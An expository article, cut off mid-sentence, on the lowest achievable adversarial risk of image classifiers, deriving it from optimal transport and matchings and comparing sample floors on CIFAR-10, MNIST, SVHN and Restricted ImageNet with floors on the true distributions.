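# Optimal adversarial risk on well-separated samples and on true data distributions

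## Adversarial risk, perturbation budgets, samples and distributions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign with a perturbation that makes an autonomous car read it as a "max speed" sign. The optimal adversarial risk is the lowest error rate that any system, whatever its defences, could reach against an adversary who makes such alterations within a fixed limit. It depends only on the data and the limit.

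In 2019 researchers began to compute this minimum for standard image datasets. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) found that it is zero for two classes of CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 60,000 small colour photographs, even when the adversary may shift every colour value by up to 40/255 of its range. Researchers usually allow 8/255. Pydi and Jog warn, however, that the minimum may not be zero for the true distributions from which the photographs came. Both statements can be true, because the risk on a sample of photographs is a different quantity from the risk on the distributions behind it.

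### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A classifier is a rule that assigns one label from a fixed list to every possible input. For CIFAR-10, the inputs are images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the labels are ten categories such as plane, car, bird and cat. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers commonly rescale these from the 0-to-255 range of image files to the range from 0 to 1, so one step on the old scale becomes 1/255. An image is then a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. Pydi and Jog worked with classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs because the dataset numbers its classes from zero.

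The size of a perturbation δ, the list of 3,072 changes that an adversary makes to an image, is commonly measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). If the adversary raises one colour value of one pixel by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation has size 0.5 in both norms. If the adversary shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255, the size is about 0.031 in ℓ∞ but about 1.74 in ℓ2, because the ℓ2 norm accumulates many small changes.

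The perturbation budget, written ε, is the greatest distance by which the adversary may move an input in the chosen norm. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, or 0.157, lets the adversary move a colour value of 0.5 anywhere between 0.343 and 0.657. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the budgets for their public CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. They took these values from earlier work, which aimed for budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. The ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary move every colour value by eight steps out of 255 at once, while the ℓ2 budget, spread evenly over the whole image, allows only about 2.3 steps per value. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks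 of this strength are unrealistic, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images.

Budgets of this kind describe real attackers poorly, since real attackers need not stay within a norm bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends them on the grounds that they are well defined and that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

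### Adversarial risk and its lowest value

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier errs on an input after the adversary's worst allowed move, judged by the label the input had before the move. For a classifier f and an input x with label y,

R_ε(f) = Pr[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ].

One minus this quantity is the classifier's robust accuracy, the figure that leaderboards report.

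A simple example is a classifier that labels pictures "night" or "day" from their overall brightness, a number from 0 to 1. Night pictures are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, day pictures are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and the two are equally common. The classifier answers "day" above 0.5 and "night" otherwise, so it makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. With a budget of 0.05, it still makes none, because the adversary cannot raise a night picture above 0.45 or lower a day picture below 0.55. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can move every night picture brighter than 0.3 and every day picture darker than 0.7 past the threshold. These pictures make up a quarter of each class, so the adversarial risk is 25 percent.

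Judging predictions by the original label is one way to define adversarial risk. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe two alternatives from earlier work. One counts any change in the classifier's prediction, right or wrong. The other compares the prediction with the correct label of the altered input. Pydi and Jog point out that under this second definition, a classifier that always gives the correct label has zero risk at every budget, so the minimum risk would be zero and not worth computing. When the original label is the standard, even this classifier can have nonzero risk, because the adversary may move an input into another class's region. The definitions nearly agree for small budgets, provided that a small perturbation doesn't change the true label.

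The optimal adversarial risk, or risk floor, is the smallest adversarial risk that any classifier at all can have:

R*_ε = inf_f R_ε(f).

"Any classifier at all" includes rules that nobody could train or even write down. In the toy problem with a budget of 0.2, moving the cut-off does not help. A cut-off of 0.4 protects all the day pictures but exposes half of the night pictures, again 25 percent overall. More sophisticated rules do no better, because the adversary can turn a night picture at 0.3 and a day picture at 0.7 into the same picture at 0.5, and any classifier will get one of the two wrong. The floor for this problem is therefore 25 percent at a budget of 0.2. It is zero for every budget up to 0.1, which is half the gap between the classes.

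With no adversary present (ε = 0), the floor is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can have on unaltered inputs. It is zero in the toy problem, but adding dusk pictures can raise it. If the night pictures spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and the day pictures from 0.4 to 1, a third of all pictures fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where both labels are equally likely. Every classifier gets half of those wrong, so the Bayes error is one sixth. An adversary cannot lower the error, so the floor is at least one sixth at every budget.

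The Bayes error for photographs depends partly on how the labels were produced. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) illustrates this with CIFAR-10, whose original labels can be treated as if annotators had seen the full-size images. For CIFAR-10H, a companion dataset, people labelled the shrunken versions, which was harder and left more uncertainty about the right label.

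### True distributions, samples and supports

Every quantity so far is a probability, so it is defined with respect to a distribution. The true distribution is the unknown distribution from which the data come. For the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, it covers all the photographs that could have entered the collection, including those that did not, each with its own likelihood. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts with a setting in which the learner receives a finite set of labelled examples from an unknown distribution, and the adversary then receives a fresh example from the same distribution and alters it. Anyone who uses a classifier wants low risk on those fresh examples.

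The empirical distribution of a sample is fully known, since it puts equal weight on each sample point and none elsewhere. In a sample of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, each image has probability 1/10,000, and a picture that differs from one of them by a single colour step has probability zero unless it is also in the sample. The sample floor is the optimal adversarial risk on the empirical distribution, and the true floor is the optimal adversarial risk on the true distribution. Pydi and Jog's value of zero at a budget of 40/255 is a sample floor, but their warning is about the true floor.

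The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability or, loosely, the set of inputs that can occur. In the toy problem without dusk, the support of the night class is the interval from 0 to 0.4. The support of an empirical distribution is the set of sample points, so the supports of two classes in a sample can be far apart even when the true supports are close together or overlap.

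Suppose a sample consists of two night pictures, at brightness 0.1 and 0.35, and two day pictures, at 0.7 and 0.9. The closest points of different classes are 0.35 apart, so the sample floor is zero for every budget below 0.175. These four points could have come from the problem without dusk, where the true floor is zero up to a budget of 0.1 and reaches 12.5 percent at 0.15, or from the version with dusk, where the true floor never drops below one sixth. In one dimension, a larger sample would soon show which, because we could see whether any pictures fall between 0.4 and 0.6. It is much less obvious what can be learned from several thousand images in 3,072 dimensions.

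### What the minimum is good for

When a classifier does badly under attack, we can't tell from that result alone whether the training method or the problem is at fault. The top entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues printed, a network from March 2021, got 92.23 percent of unaltered test images right and 66.56 percent under attack at a budget of 8/255. The second number is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find more errors and an exact computation is in general intractable. If the lowest achievable error at that budget were 30 percent, better training could gain very little, but if it were zero, all of the network's errors under attack, about a third of the images, would be avoidable in principle.

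Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write this division as an identity. In the notation above, the amount by which a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the Bayes error is

R_ε(f) − R*_0 = [R_ε(f) − R*_ε] + [R*_ε − R*_0].

A better classifier could remove the first bracket, but the second is due to the adversary and remains even when the distribution is known perfectly. In the toy problem without dusk, with a budget of 0.2, a classifier that always answers "day" has an adversarial risk of 50 percent, while the Bayes error is zero. Of those 50 percentage points, 25 come from the choice of classifier and 25 are unavoidable.

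Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the floor can also be used to judge whether a budget is large or small for a given dataset. With two equally common classes, a floor near one half means that no classifier can do much better than random guessing, so comparing defences at that budget would be pointless.

### The dispute of 2018 to 2020

Researchers first demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013 and then proposed many defences, but stronger attacks soon broke most of them. These failures led to interest in the floor. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that some problems make such failures unavoidable. If the classes spread through the cube of possible images without being too concentrated anywhere, then for any classifier there is at least one class in which almost every image is either misclassified or a small change away from being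 misclassified. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued for a different limit by constructing a distribution on which any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, however much data it learns from. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based a training method on the same trade-off. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied with measurements of four image datasets. They found that the classes are well separated compared with the usual budgets, and concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task. They cited the recent computations of a zero floor as further evidence.

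Later work by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than the inevitability theorems assume, which weakens the case for inevitability. But in the same experiments, adversarial examples against trained networks became easier to construct as image resolution rose, and the researchers did not settle why. On accuracy, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that if the family of available classifiers is rich enough, a robust classifier's decision regions need only differ from those of the best ordinary classifier by a distance of order √ε, or of order ε when the ordinary classifier's boundary is regular enough.

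Some take the zero minimum risk as evidence that image classes really are far enough apart for robust classification, so that an accurate classifier which withstands these attacks exists and only has to be found. Others take it as a fact about a finite set of photographs, which leaves the minimum risk on the true distribution unknown. The two sides disagree about whether the true classes overlap or nearly touch, whether a picture of a cat still deserves the label "cat" after a shift of 40/255, and what a zero minimum implies about the classifiers that people manage to train. Neither side disputes the computation, which rests on a theorem that turns the search over all classifiers into a problem about distances between the two classes.

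## How the lowest possible risk follows from distances between the classes

Without an adversary, the best classifier gives each input the label that is more likely there. This rule fails once an adversary can move inputs. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) point out in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that the loss at an input then depends on the classifier's answers throughout the surrounding ball of radius ε, so we can't choose the best label for one input without considering its neighbours. We can still find the lowest possible risk without searching through classifiers. For two equally common classes, it depends only on how much of one class can be paired with the other across distances of at most 2ε.

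### Two inputs within 2ε of each other

Suppose a picture of a cat, x, and a picture of a dog, x′, are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 is a valid input because its colour values lie between those of the two pictures. It is at most ε from each, so the adversary can turn either picture into m. Every classifier therefore errs on at least one of the two, as with the night picture at 0.3 and the day picture at 0.7.

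If the pictures x and x′ are more than 2ε apart, no input is within ε of both. A classifier can then protect both pictures by labeling every input within ε of x "cat" and every input within ε of x′ "dog".

Bhagoji and colleagues call two inputs adversarially indistinguishable if the adversary can turn them into the same input. Their definition also covers adversaries whose limits aren't defined by a norm. The threshold of 2ε relies on midpoints, which exist in every normed space but not in every metric space. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) give the example of a space where any two different points are at distance 1. With a budget of ε = ½, all points in that space are within 2ε of each other, but the adversary can't move any of them.

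Two close pairs guarantee two errors only if they share no picture. If one cat is close to two dogs, a classifier can get the cat wrong and both dogs right. To count unavoidable errors, we therefore need a matching, a set of pairs in which no picture appears twice.

### The theorem for two equally likely classes

For general distributions, we pair probability instead of individual pictures. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the two classes. A coupling π is a joint distribution of two inputs, X and X′, in which X on its own has distribution p₀ and X′ on its own has distribution p₁. The transport cost D_ε is the least share of probability that any coupling must pair across more than 2ε:

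D_ε(p₀, p₁) = inf_π π(‖X − X′‖ > 2ε).

The name comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest ways to move one distribution onto another. In this case, moving probability is free up to a distance of 2ε and costs 1 per unit beyond it. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues and of Pydi and Jog states that

R*_ε = ½ (1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)).

If a coupling can pair all points of one class with points of the other that lie within 2ε, D_ε is zero and the lowest possible risk is one half. If no coupling can pair any points that closely, D_ε is one and the lowest possible risk is zero. When ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

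We can check the theorem on the night and day pictures, whose brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. With a budget of 0.2, a coupling can pair pictures up to 0.4 apart without adding to D_ε. We pair each night picture of brightness b between 0.2 and 0.4 with the day picture of brightness b + 0.4. This pairs half of each class. No coupling can pair more than half within that distance, because day pictures brighter than 0.8 are more than 0.4 away from every night picture. So D_ε is one half, and the floor is 25 percent, as before. Similarly, Pydi and Jog calculate that for any two evenly spread intervals, the floor is half the share of the wider class that lies within 2ε of the narrower interval.

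**Why no classifier can beat the bound.** Take any classifier f. Let e₀(x) be 1 if the adversary can make f err on a class-0 input x, and 0 otherwise, and define e₁ in the same way for class 1. Since the classes are equally likely,

R_ε(f) = ½ (E[e₀(X)] + E[e₁(X′)]).

Each average involves only one of the two classes, so we may compute both under any coupling π. Whenever X and X′ are within 2ε of each other, the midpoint argument gives e₀(X) + e₁(X′) ≥ 1. It follows that

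R_ε(f) ≥ ½ π(‖X − X′‖ ≤ 2ε) = ½ (1 − π(‖X − X′‖ > 2ε)).

This holds for every coupling, and the couplings that pair the most probability within 2ε give R_ε(f) ≥ ½ (1 − D_ε).

**Why some classifier reaches it.** This direction uses Strassen's theorem, an older result about couplings. Let S be a closed set of inputs, and let N_2ε(S) be the set of all inputs within 2ε of S. The class-1 probability in S can pair within 2ε only with class-0 probability in N_2ε(S). If there is too little of that, the surplus must pair across a longer distance, so D_ε is at least p₁(S) − p₀(N_2ε(S)). Strassen's theorem says that the best choice of S leaves no gap:

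D_ε = sup_S [ p₁(S) − p₀(N_2ε(S)) ].

Every set S also gives us a classifier, which answers 1 within ε of S and 0 everywhere else. A class-1 input in S is safe, because the adversary can't move it farther than ε from S. A class-0 input outside N_2ε(S) is safe as well: it starts more than 2ε from S, so it ends more than ε away. The classifier can err only on class-1 inputs outside S and class-0 inputs inside N_2ε(S), so its risk is at most

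½ [ 1 − p₁(S) + p₀(N_2ε(S)) ].

If we choose S so that its surplus is close to D_ε, this risk is close to ½ (1 − D_ε), so the upper and lower bounds match. For the night and day pictures with a budget of 0.2, the best S is the set of inputs with brightness 0.8 or more. The resulting classifier labels inputs with brightness 0.6 or more as "day". It has the lowest possible risk, although an attacker can make it misclassify the darker half of the day pictures.

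Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves the lowest possible risk. The remaining technical difficulties arise with very irregular decision regions, because the set of inputs within ε of such a region may have no well-defined probability. Pydi and Jog avoided this problem in 2019 by allowing only closed regions for one of the labels, and their 2022 paper removes that restriction. Awasthi and colleagues, correcting an earlier version of their own work, prove that an optimal classifier exists for every norm. The formula for the lowest possible risk is the same in all of these papers.

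Pydi and Jog (2022) also show that D_ε in the theorem is the smallest total variation distance the adversary can achieve by moving the probability of each class by at most ε. The lowest possible risk is therefore the largest Bayes error the adversary can create. The adversary can fix the altered distributions before anyone picks a classifier, so it can force at least this much risk if it knows the data, even without access to the classifier.

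### Counting pairs in a sample

In a sample with n images per class, each image carries a share 1/n of its class. A coupling may split that share among several partners, but splitting doesn't lower the minimum cost, so we only need to consider one-to-one pairings. Let M be the size of the largest matching among opposite-class pairs within 2ε. The best pairing has M close pairs and n − M distant ones. So D_ε = (n − M)/n, and the sample floor is

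R*_ε = M/(2n).

We can also derive this formula without transport theory. We draw a dot for every image and a line between any two images of opposite classes that are within 2ε of each other. A classifier errs on at least one end of every line, so the images it gets wrong must together touch every line. Conversely, if we delete any set of images that touches every line, the remaining images of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then give the ball of radius ε around each remaining image that image's label, so it errs on none of them. The smallest possible number of errors is thus the size of the smallest set that touches every line.

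König's theorem states that when all the lines run between two groups of dots, this size equals the number of lines in the largest matching, which is M. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite spaces their theorem is essentially König's, in a version also credited to Egerváry. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) proves a counterpart of the deletion argument for distributions, in which the lowest possible risk is the least probability that we must remove to leave the classes more than 2ε apart.

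Bhagoji and colleagues first fill an n × n matrix with the distances between the images of one class and those of the other. They then replace each distance with 1 if it exceeds 2ε and with 0 if it doesn't. Finally, they solve an assignment problem, choosing one entry from each row and column so that the sum is as small as possible. The Python library SciPy has a routine for this. The minimum sum is n − M, the number of pairs that have to be distant, and it determines the lowest possible risk. With 5,000 images per class, the matrix has 25 million entries, but the distances are the same for every budget, so only the threshold and the assignment need repeating. The procedure doesn't require training a network or running an attack, and its result is exact for the sample.

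### An example on a line

Suppose class A has points at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class B has points at 5, 9, 10 and 11. The distances between them are:

| | B at 5 | B at 9 | B at 10 | B at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A at 0** | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **A at 1** | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **A at 2** | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **A at 6** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The smallest distance is 1, between the A point at 6 and the B point at 5. If the budget ε is below 0.5, no pair is within 2ε, so the lowest possible risk is zero. At 0.5, the adversary can move both of these points to 5.5, so every classifier gets at least one of the eight points wrong. At 1.5, pairs at distance 3 are also within 2ε. We can then match 2 with 5 and 6 with 9, so M is 2.

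| Budget ε | M | Floor | A classifier that reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A below 3.5 and between 5.5 and 7.5, otherwise B |
| 0.5 to just under 1.5 | 1 | 1/8 | A below 3.5, otherwise B |
| 1.5 to just under 3.5 | 2 | 1/4 | A below 5.5, otherwise B |
| 3.5 to just under 4 | 3 | 3/8 | A below 5, otherwise B |
| 4 or more | 4 | 1/2 | A everywhere |

The lowest possible risk stays at 1/4 for budgets between 1.5 and 3.5, although more pairs come within 2ε of each other as the budget grows. At a budget of 2.5, seven pairs are that close, and all eight points have a neighbour of the opposite class within 2ε. But every one of those pairs includes the point at 5 or the point at 6, so a classifier that accepts errors on those two can be robust on the other six. The share of points with a close neighbour in the other class can therefore be much larger than the lowest possible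 risk.

Average distances are not a good guide either. Pydi and Jog derive a simpler lower bound from W₁, the average distance across which probability must move to turn one class into the other:

R*_ε ≥ ½ (1 − W₁/(2ε)).

Here W₁ is 6.5, so the bound is uninformative until the budget exceeds 3.25, where the lowest possible risk is already 1/4. At a budget of 4, the bound is about 9 percent, even though no classifier can do better than guessing.

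### When the floor is exactly zero

The sample floor is zero exactly when M is zero, that is, when every pair of points from opposite classes is more than 2ε apart. We can test this with the smallest entry in the distance matrix, without solving the assignment problem, because the floor is zero for budgets below half that distance and positive from there on. Classes are r-separated if points from different classes are always at least 2r apart, so an r-separated sample has a zero floor at every budget below r.

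Accounts of the result are often less precise than this. Pydi and Jog, for instance, explain the lowest possible risk of zero for CIFAR-10 by noting that "a major fraction of the data points" are well separated. That would explain why the risk is small, but not why it is zero. If 99 percent of the images in each class are more than 2ε from every image of the other class, M is at most 1 percent of n, and the lowest possible risk is at most half a percent. It is exactly zero only if every image is more than 2ε from every image of the other class.

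With 5,000 images per class, one close pair makes the floor 1/10,000, and each further pair adds at most another 1/10,000. Ten close pairs with no image in common would make it 0.001, which looks the same as 0 on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.5. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a good classifier for those images. It matters more for an argument that the two classes are separated, because a single close pair can disprove that.

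For a true distribution, the relevant distance is the distance between the supports of the two classes, which is the greatest lower bound on the distance between a possible input of one class and a possible input of the other. There are three cases.

If the supports of the two classes are more than 2ε apart, the lowest possible adversarial risk is zero. A classifier that answers 1 within ε of the support of class 1, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors, because the adversary can't move a class-0 input into that region. Theoretical work such as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses this as a standard example of zero optimal risk.

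If the supports are less than 2ε apart, the floor is positive. To see why, choose a point x₀ in the support of class 0 and a point x₁ in the support of class 1 whose distance is 2ε − g for some g > 0. Draw a ball of radius g/2 around each. Any point in one ball is then within 2ε of any point in the other. Both balls carry positive probability: if one carried none, we could cut its interior out of the support and still have a closed set with all of the probability, but the support is by definition the smallest such set. Let q be the smaller of p₀(ball around x₀) and p₁(ball around x₁). A coupling can pair an amount q of probability between the balls and the rest in any way at all. So D_ε is at most 1 − q, and

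R*_ε ≥ q/2 > 0.

The argument gives no useful estimate of the floor's size, since q can be extremely small.

If the supports are exactly 2ε apart, the lowest possible risk depends on whether single points have positive probability. In the example on the line they do, and the lowest risk jumps to 1/8 as soon as the budget reaches 0.5. The night and day pictures are spread smoothly, so with a gap of 0.2 and a budget of 0.1 their lowest risk is still zero. The adversary could confuse only the brightest night picture with the darkest day picture, and these have probability zero. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that, in general, if the distribution has a density, the lowest risk is zero even at exactly 2ε.

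If the supports of two classes touch, the floor is positive at every budget above zero, because the distance between them is zero, which is less than 2ε for every positive ε. This is true even if the classes don't overlap and the Bayes error is zero. For example, if night pictures are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and day pictures from 0.5 to 1, a cut-off at 0.5 makes no errors on unaltered pictures, but the floor at budget ε is 2ε (for budgets up to 0.25), or 2 percent at a budget of 0.01.

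How fast the lowest possible risk rises with the budget ε depends on how much probability lies near where the classes touch. If the density of pictures falls linearly to zero at 0.5, the lowest possible risk for small budgets is 4ε², compared with 2ε for evenly spread pictures. At a budget of 0.01, that is 0.04 percent instead of 2 percent. Showing that the supports of the classes touch is therefore enough to prove that the lowest possible risk of a true distribution is positive, but showing that it is large also requires knowing how common the nearby inputs are.

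### Unequal classes and more than two classes

The theorem extends to classes of different sizes. If class 0 is T times as common as class 1, with T ≥ 1, the formula in Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper becomes

R*_ε = (1/(T + 1)) · [ 1 − inf_q D_ε(q, p₁) ],

where q ranges over the probability distributions that fit inside T·p₀, meaning that q gives no set more than T times the probability that p₀ gives it. Because the common class has more probability than the rare one can use, the adversary is free to choose which part of it to pair. For a sample with n₀ and n₁ points in the two classes, the floor is M/(n₀ + n₁). It can't exceed the share of the rarer class, since a classifier that always gives the more common label errs only on the rarer one.

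With more than two classes, comparing pairs is not enough to determine the lowest possible risk. If images of a cat, a dog and a fox are all within ε of the same image, the adversary can turn any of them into it, and a classifier can classify only one of the three correctly. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, therefore group points from all K classes simultaneously instead of pairing points from two. They prove that the adversary's problem can be solved by finding the best attack on every possible group of at most K points, and then the best way to divide the data into such groups.

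The choice of norm also matters for such groups. In the ℓ∞ norm, three points that are pairwise within 2ε always have a common point within ε of all three, but in the ℓ2 norm they may not. If three equally likely points from three classes form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε in the ℓ2 norm, the adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A classifier that gives a single label to each input must then err on at least two of the three, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. García Trillos and colleagues also allow classifiers that divide their answer between labels in fixed proportions. Such a classifier can split its answer equally between the two classes at the midpoint of each side, which lowers the risk to 1/2. With two classes, dividing the answer doesn't lower the lowest possible risk.

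Whether the lowest possible risk is zero still depends only on pairwise distances. If all points from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around points of different classes don't overlap, and a classifier can label them all correctly. If the lowest possible risk is positive for any two classes on their own, it is also positive for the whole problem, because adding more labels doesn't help a classifier separate those two. For example, if two of ten equally common classes have a lowest possible risk of r on their own, the lowest possible risk for all ten is at least r/5.

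## The case that image classes are far enough apart for robust classification

Some researchers take the optimal adversarial risk of zero as evidence that robust classification is possible. They have measured the distances between classes in several datasets and shown how to build a robust classifier if the classes themselves, and not only the samples, are that far apart. They also argue that the theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable may not apply to photographs, because photographs fill so little of the space of possible images.

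### Floors for pairs of classes

Bhagoji and colleagues computed sample floors for CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same greyscale format as MNIST). From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. They call the choice of classes arbitrary and report similar results for others.

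Their main experiments use the ℓ2 norm because they found the classes so well separated in ℓ∞ that the floor on adversarial risk was of little interest. For cats and horses, the ℓ∞ floor stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it is zero at almost every budget below 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to one half, as it would for any images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an adversary with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey.

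In ℓ2, the adversary needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce every classifier to guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. But part of the difference must come from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so the same average change per value produces an ℓ2 distance about twice as large in CIFAR-10.

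Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5 in the same three datasets and in SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, they used 5,000 random images per class. They too found very similar results for other pairs. For the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, they found that the optimal adversarial risk is zero for ℓ∞ budgets as high as 40/255. It is also zero at an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the leaderboard's 0.5.

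A zero floor at 40/255 in ℓ∞ means that every cat in the sample differs from every dog by more than 80/255 in at least one of the 3,072 colour values. Two photographs can meet this condition fairly easily, since a single bright spot can be enough. The ℓ2 result is stronger evidence of separation. A zero floor at a budget of 3 means that every cat is more than 6 away from every dog, a root-mean-square difference of more than about 28 steps out of 255 over the whole image.

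### Distances across all classes

Yang and colleagues measured distances between all the classes of a dataset at once. For every training image and every test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. One of their four datasets is Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs from part of ImageNet into nine classes; they used the photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. All distances are in ℓ∞.

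| Dataset | Training images | Usual budget ε | Smallest train–train distance | Divided by 2ε | Smallest test–train distance | Divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 0.220 | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 0.110 | 1.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 0.224 | 22 |

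Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the typical budget. They divide by ε, but the floor depends on 2ε, so the relevant margins are half as large. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its floor is zero only for budgets below 0.047, or 12/255. Restricted ImageNet has a very large margin mainly because its budget is little more than one colour step. At 8/255 its margin would be 2.9. Every margin in the table is still above 1, so the floor is zero for all four training sets at the usual budgets.

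The classes are far enough apart only after a few images are removed. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", and another picture clearly mislabelled as "1". Yang and colleagues left out these three examples. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy.

With the duplicates included, the optimal adversarial risk is positive at every perturbation budget, including zero, because no classifier can give the same image two different labels. But deleting three of the 73,257 examples is enough to separate the SVHN classes, so the optimal risk on the full training set is at most 0.004 percent for budgets below 0.047. Most of these pairs seem to be labelling errors, and if they are, they are also poor evidence that images of different digits are close to each other.

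The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 equals 54/255, so the floor for the whole training set is zero only for budgets below 27/255. That is the correct figure for the claim that all ten classes are separated. Pydi and Jog found a floor of zero for cats and dogs at a larger budget, 40/255. Both results can be right, because the closest pair in the whole training set can be closer than the closest cat and dog. The training set contains more than 1.1 billion pairs of images from different classes, of which only 25 million are a cat and a dog, so the closest pair may well come from two other classes. It could even be a cat and a dog, because the effect of a single pair would be too small to see on Pydi and Jog's plot.

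Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the smallest distances between classes in other datasets, because researchers usually choose a budget without justifying it, even though whether a perturbation is small depends on the data. For a subset of CIFAR-10 they found an ℓ∞ distance of 0.27, compared with 0.212 for the full training set, which again shows that the minimum falls as the sample grows. The distance was also 0.27 for Tiny ImageNet, with 98,139 images in 200 classes, so the optimal adversarial risk on those images is zero for budgets up to about 34/255. For German traffic signs, the kind of image in the standard stop-sign example, the distance was only 0.07, which puts the limit at roughly 9/255, barely above the usual budget.

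Measurements for larger or more recent datasets are hard to find. In their survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure separation on a concrete dataset.

### Is the separation due to the classes?

Points in a 3,072-dimensional space tend to be far apart whatever their labels, so large distances between classes might have nothing to do with the classes. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the images random labels and measuring the distances again.

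| Dataset | Smallest train–train distance, original labels | Smallest train–train distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The distances fall in every dataset, which means the closest pairs of images tend to belong to the same class, as we'd expect if the classes were separated.

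But the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images are still more than 0.062 apart, so their sample floor at 8/255 is zero too, even though no classifier could predict random labels for new images, with or without an adversary. A zero floor alone is therefore weak evidence, and the optimistic reading has to rely on the difference between 0.212 and 0.125, which concerns only the closest pairs. Averaged over all CIFAR-10 training images, the distance to the nearest image with another label is 0.479 with the original labels and 0.476 with random ones.

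Not every labelled dataset is as well separated as the image datasets. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, examined datasets from research on interpretable models, such as a bank's records of which clients opened an account after a marketing call. On most of these datasets, they had to remove some points, though fewer than 12 percent, to reach r-separation with r of at least 0.05. For SVHN, removing three of the 73,257 images was enough to restore a comparable margin, with r at 0.047. The scales differ somewhat because yes-or-no features in their data take the values −1 and 1.

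### A robust classifier built from distances

The optimal adversarial risk is zero when the supports of the classes are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a smooth scoring function can achieve zero risk in this case.

Suppose the classes are r-separated, and let X_i be the set of all possible inputs of class i. For any input x, let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from x to the nearest point of X_i. The construction gives each class a score,

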